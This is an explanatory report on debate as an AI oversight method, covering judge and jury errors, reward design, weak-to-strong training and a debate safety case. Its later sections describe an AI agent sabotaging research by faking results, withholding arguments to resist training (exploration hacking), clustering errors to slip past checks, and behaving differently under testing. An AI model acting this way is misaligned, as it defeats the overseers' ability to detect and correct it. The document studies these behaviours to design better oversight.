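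Real judges seem to share many errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct, then formed every three-judge jury from the five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. By comparison, if three judges were each right 88% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right 96% of the time. Choosing judges whose errors differ might help, but it requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong.

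People may share biases too. Liu and colleagues studied debates in which one side used a biased style of argument and judges explained their verdicts in writing. The judges sided with the biased debater 121 times out of 196. Those who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, though the samples were small.

### Which failures experiments can detect

When the right answers are known, current experiments can measure how often debates end in the wrong verdict, but they are much less able to show why.

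| Failure | What current experiments can detect | What they can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's systematic errors | Wrong verdicts on questions with known answers | Errors on tasks without an answer key |
| Errors shared by a jury | Judges making the same mistakes on known questions | Whether agreement on an open question means they are right |
| Obfuscated arguments | Acceptance of a wrong answer | Whether any critic could feasibly have found the flaw |
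| True but unstable arguments | Rejection of a correct answer | Whether the argument's structure or the judge caused it |
| Failure to learn honest play | Rewards and estimates that don't improve | Whether a high reward reflects honesty or a weak opponent |

The prover-estimator paper suggests that developers could use Alice's average payoff to judge whether training succeeded, which would be very useful when nobody knows the correct answers. But the upper limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff applies only when Bob plays well against her. If he is weak, she can earn a high payoff while lying, so developers would need separate evidence that Bob is strong.

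A critic's failure to find an error doesn't establish that the argument was obfuscated. When Arcadia Alignment's strongest critics couldn't find an input that made a faulty program fail, the hidden tests contained one, so the flaw could be found and the critics probably lacked skill. Kenton and colleagues used competition problems, where one sentence can often identify the error. Such problems are unlikely to produce the long arguments in which obfuscation is most dangerous. Their judge and debaters also had similar architectures and training, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a gap between people and much more capable AI could cause different kinds of failure.

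The prime-number example would make a better test. Experimenters could multiply two primes, keep them secret, and train a proposer to argue that the product is prime. They would know the right answer and where the false claim was, and could make that claim harder to find by choosing larger primes. If critics found the lie with small numbers but could only guess with large ones, the failure would be due to obfuscation rather than poor criticism. Running prover-estimator debate on the same numbers would show whether a trained estimator can remove the liar's advantage without finding the factor. The experimenters would also need stable arguments with known answers, such as majorities of checkable claims, to check that the estimator wasn't winning by doubting everything.

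## Converting an accuracy-oriented debate system into a supervision method

No published study appears to have converted a working cooperative debate system into one that supervises its own models. But existing experiments and proofs suggest how a developer could do it by changing one element at a time.

In a system like the one Du and colleagues described, three copies of a model each write a program for a question and revise it twice after reading the others' work. The system then takes a majority vote. This takes nine model calls per question. If two of the first programs crash when the input list is empty and the third doesn't, all three may crash after the two revisions, and the vote will then be unanimous.

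### Replacing the vote with a weaker judge

The developer first has a smaller model decide which program to accept. This smaller model stands in for a supervisor who is less able than the models being supervised, and its verdict doesn't depend on the copies agreeing.

Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per solution in the 2026 training runs. At that rate, judging three final programs adds 24 calls, for a total of 33. Repeated sampling smooths out a judge's inconsistency, but a judge that never checks empty lists will usually miss the bug in all eight samples.

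A judge brought in after the debaters have revised their answers may also have little disagreement left to resolve. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models vote on whether programs were correct, first independently and then after reading each other's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 programs with usable votes in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion, while accuracy changed by less than one point. At least one model dissented from about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions before the discussion, but from none after three rounds.

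Shu then replaced one model's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests. Before the discussion, this corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 substitutions. After the discussion, it never changed the outcome, because one vote can only change a 4–3 split and almost none remained. A judge that can overrule the panel doesn't need a close vote, but without close votes it loses a useful clue about which decisions to doubt. Shu cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which a model read the whole debate and could overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

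Asking each model to look again, without showing it any other votes, produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity, so persuasion was not the main cause of the agreement. The 291 programs were also easier than average, because the study dropped any program for which a model's answer was unreadable, and most of those were contested. Still, the judge should see the first answers, before the copies revise them.

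### Opposing the rewards

The copies need opposing rewards as well as a judge. Suppose the judge would accept the crashing program 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time if a copy pointed out the bug. If all three copies are rewarded when the judge accepts the group's program, a copy that points out the bug cuts its own expected reward from 0.8 to 0.2. Suppose instead that one copy defends the program for a reward of r, the share of judge votes in its favour, and another attacks it for 1 − r. Pointing out the bug then raises the attacker's reward from 0.2 to 0.8.

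Rewarding each copy for its own program isn't enough either. A copy then gains nothing by exposing a bug in another copy's program, and its safest strategy may be to imitate whatever the judge seems to rate highly.

The simplest way to give the debaters opposing rewards is to pick two first programs that disagree and assign a debater to each. With two speeches per debater and eight verdicts, this takes 15 calls: three for the first programs, four for the speeches and eight for the judge.

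At this stage the rewards are logged but not used for training, so the debaters' weights stay fixed. The developer can still prompt the debaters to oppose each other, as many experiments have. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debaters were instructed not to concede and that "winning the game is the primary objective", but losing a debate had no effect on how they argued the next one. Prompting draws out objections a model can already produce, whereas training on a reward makes the objections that won more likely in future, including unsound ones.

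Rewards can also override a prompt. In the Google DeepMind runs, critics told to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end of training. A developer therefore can't get a fair-minded critic through prompting alone if the reward favors different behavior.

Opposition may not be the best way to inform a judge when the models aren't being trained. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directed models to work together to find the crux of their disagreement and examine the evidence. Non-expert model judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. This is a good reason to try collaboration in a system that only needs better verdicts. But the result doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded the models for the judge's approval, because cooperating models could then be rewarded for leaving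 out the crux.

Assigning sides leaves two problems. One debater has to defend the crashing program, so training would reward it for making a false answer convincing. And if all three first programs crash, neither side is right.

### Letting the proposer choose its answer

The next change is to the proposer-and-critic format, which doesn't need a second answer to debate. The proposer can now get a higher reward by being right, and the developer can measure the proposer's accuracy separately from the judge's.

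Each answer takes 10 calls: one program, one critique and eight verdicts. To keep the old system's choice among three answers, the developer can run this process three times and pick the program with the most votes. That takes 30 calls, but only six go to the larger model, compared with nine in the original system.

Before going further, the developer should run the test Elasky and colleagues proposed, which checks whether the critic classifies programs better than the judge does alone. If it doesn't, the extra calls probably won't help. If it does, the system may already choose better answers, but the proposer still makes the same mistakes because its weights haven't changed.

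### Training the weights

Training is meant to make the proposer's own answers more accurate. One set of weights can play both roles, as long as each turn is trained only on the reward for the role being played. Opposed rewards matter more during training than they do with fixed weights. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, training debaters made the judge more accurate, while training consultants didn't.

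Suppose the developer samples eight versions of the turn being trained. Training the proposer on a question then takes eight programs, eight critiques and 64 verdicts, or 80 calls. Training the critic takes one program, eight critiques and 64 verdicts, or 73 calls. If each role gets half the questions, the average is 76.5 calls per question.

| System | Larger-model calls per question | Judge calls per question | Total |
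|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies answer, revise twice and vote | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Judge rates the three final answers | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Two debaters defend assigned answers | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Proposer and critic, one answer | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Proposer and critic, best of three answers | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Training, average of the two roles | 12.5 | 64 | 76.5 |
| Trained proposer answers alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

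One pass over 10,000 questions would take 765,000 calls. If the trained proposer then answers alone, it uses eight fewer calls per question than the original system, so the calls saved would equal the calls used in training after about 96,000 questions. This estimate excludes the compute needed to update the weights and counts a call to the small judge the same as a call to the larger model.

Lower running costs are useful only if the training worked. Both players now have an incentive to exploit the judge, and the critic may learn to make the judge reject correct programs.

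### Limiting and monitoring the critic

The last change protects the training signal. Word limits kept the critic from dominating in the Google DeepMind runs, but they also excluded longer explanations. Another option is to let debates end in a draw, but preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training with the judge alone.

The developer also needs to keep a set of questions with known answers out of training. Suppose the proposer answers 70% of them correctly, but the critic gets 60% of all the proposer's solutions rejected. Only 30% of the solutions are wrong, so at most half of the rejections can be correct. This check is easy to run and would catch a critic that argues against every solution.

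A better measure is a − b, the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its rate for wrong ones. If the judge accepts 90% of 140 correct answers and 30% of 60 wrong ones, the estimate is 0.60, with a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.73. An audit of this size would catch a collapse in a − b but could easily miss a slow decline. This is a weakness because Kenton and colleagues suspect that how fast a judge's reliability declines may matter more than its starting level.

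Even a well-audited system can fail on questions unlike those in the audit. The developer can add some harder cases by planting bugs in correct programs, but trained proposers may make mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

### Debate in weak-to-strong training

A developer could use debate only to produce labels, and so avoid training the debaters against each other. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model trains on labels from a weaker one, in the hope that it will outperform the weaker model.

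Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tested debate as a supervision method on science questions. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model argued for and against an answer, and an untrained 1.8-billion-parameter model judged it. The judge was right 67.6% of the time without debate and 66.7% after three rounds. The accuracy of a student trained on the judge's labels fell from 82.6% to 82.2%.

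In the same study, the larger model helped much more when it only supplied background knowledge. The judge's accuracy rose to 74.9% and the student's to 84.8%. The debates seem to have confused the small judge. On one question, it correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the subject matter of organic chemistry when asked directly, but accepted it after reading arguments for both sides.

A year later, *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reported a positive result from training the weaker model to use the debates. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for assigned answers over three turns. Four copies of Qwen-7B, each trained on correct labels and a different set of debates, learned to classify answers. Their averaged predictions then became the labels for training Qwen-14B.

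| Task | Weak model alone | Student, no debate | Student, debate labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (preferences between replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

On SciQ, the method went from closing 44% of the gap between the weak model and the correctly trained student to closing 76%. The rise on AnthropicHH, from 35% to 70%, means very little because every figure in that row is close to chance for a two-way choice.

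The gains on the other tasks were about one point or less, and they came mostly from using several debates. With a single weak model reading one debate per question, the student improved by at most 0.2 points over training without debate. Four weak models that shared the same debates did barely better. The four different debates may have given the weak models more information, or the models' errors may just have averaged out better.

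Lang and colleagues restored the weaker judge and weight training but did not reward the debaters. Their method also needs correct answers to train the judge, so it relies on the judge's skill transferring to questions without known answers. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to the conversion described here because it uses a weaker judge of debates between vision-language models to update those models. Like Lang and colleagues' method, it starts from a judged debate rather than a cooperative system.

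### The debate safety case

Even if all five changes work, the developer still has to argue that the resulting system is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case for a model trained by debate.

The setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. A separate copy of the agent advises researchers but can't run code. The questions exclude value judgements. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage research, for instance by faking results.

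The argument rests on four claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with a different policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, during deployment.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

A developer can see when rewards stop rising, but that only suggests that the debaters have settled into a stable pattern. This could happen because a model avoided certain strategies so that training couldn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a critic might consistently withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it.

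UK AISI suggests freezing the proposer and continuing to train the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the proposer wasn't holding back. The test is weaker when both roles share weights, because the critic may be holding back too. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to get a robust guarantee and expects it to require looking inside the model.

The newer protocol from Li and colleagues could make the convergence claim easier to defend, because its honest strategy works against every opponent. The developer would still have to show that training produced that strategy.

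Nobody can check all of the agent's answers directly, so UK AISI compares debate with a procedure too large to run, in which judges rule on every possible line of argument. The developer would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as this full procedure, and reasons to think the procedure is usually right. Obfuscated arguments could undermine the proof. The full procedure can also go wrong if an argument uses a word in different senses in different branches, because a judge who sees only one final claim won't notice. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

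The judges in the sketch are models that simulate people. The developer therefore has to limit both human mistakes and the models' errors in imitating people. The studies of human judges give little reason to assume that the models' imitation is accurate.

Training continues during deployment. Debate evaluates every answer and action, and the developer regularly updates the weights using the same reward as before. This rules out running the converted system with one call per answer, the option that uses the least compute. Each answer would instead take about 10 calls, slightly more than the original cooperative system used.

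To allow for rare errors, the sketch assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, then argues that sabotage would take many bad actions. For example, suppose a run has 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad. If sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions, the chance of that many occurring is less than one in a million. If it takes at least 15, the chance is about 8%.

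That calculation relies heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An average error rate of 1% could also mean that a third of runs contain 30 bad actions each and the rest contain none. A scheming agent would have reason to concentrate its errors this way, so the developer needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as their average rate.

The final paper also goes through several debates with a version of the model trained as a checker, and the company uses the paper only if it passes all of them. A sound paper with an independent 95% chance of passing each debate has about a 60% chance of passing ten. A bad paper that exploits a consistent blind spot in the judge could pass all ten.

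### What a converted system could test now

| Premise | What a developer can test now | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rewards correct answers more than wrong ones | Acceptance rates on questions with known answers | Questions without an answer key |
| Training has converged | Whether rewards and accuracy level off, and whether different runs agree | Whether a much better strategy exists |
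| The models aren't holding back | Further training of one player with the other frozen; models deliberately trained to hold back | A guarantee for a model that hides its strategy well |
| Flawed arguments don't win | Planted flaws that become steadily harder to find | Flaws beyond anyone's ability to find or plant |
| Model judges can stand in for people | Both judging the same debates | Biases they share on open questions |
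| Continued training controls drift | A change of subject partway through deployment, with known answers | Models that behave differently when they detect a test |
| Rare errors are tolerable | Attempts by a test team to cause harm with a limited number of bad actions | Forms of harm the team didn't consider |

Elasky and colleagues say their work tests only a narrow part of this, namely whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal in domains with checkable answers. A converted programming system could also measure convergence and drift, since tests can reveal when its programs are wrong.

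UK AISI says that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. It also doesn't apply where one error could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism by planning for training during deployment. But the criticism still gives someone converting an existing system a reason to decide what harm a wrong answer could do before choosing the judge, the rewards and the amount of checking.
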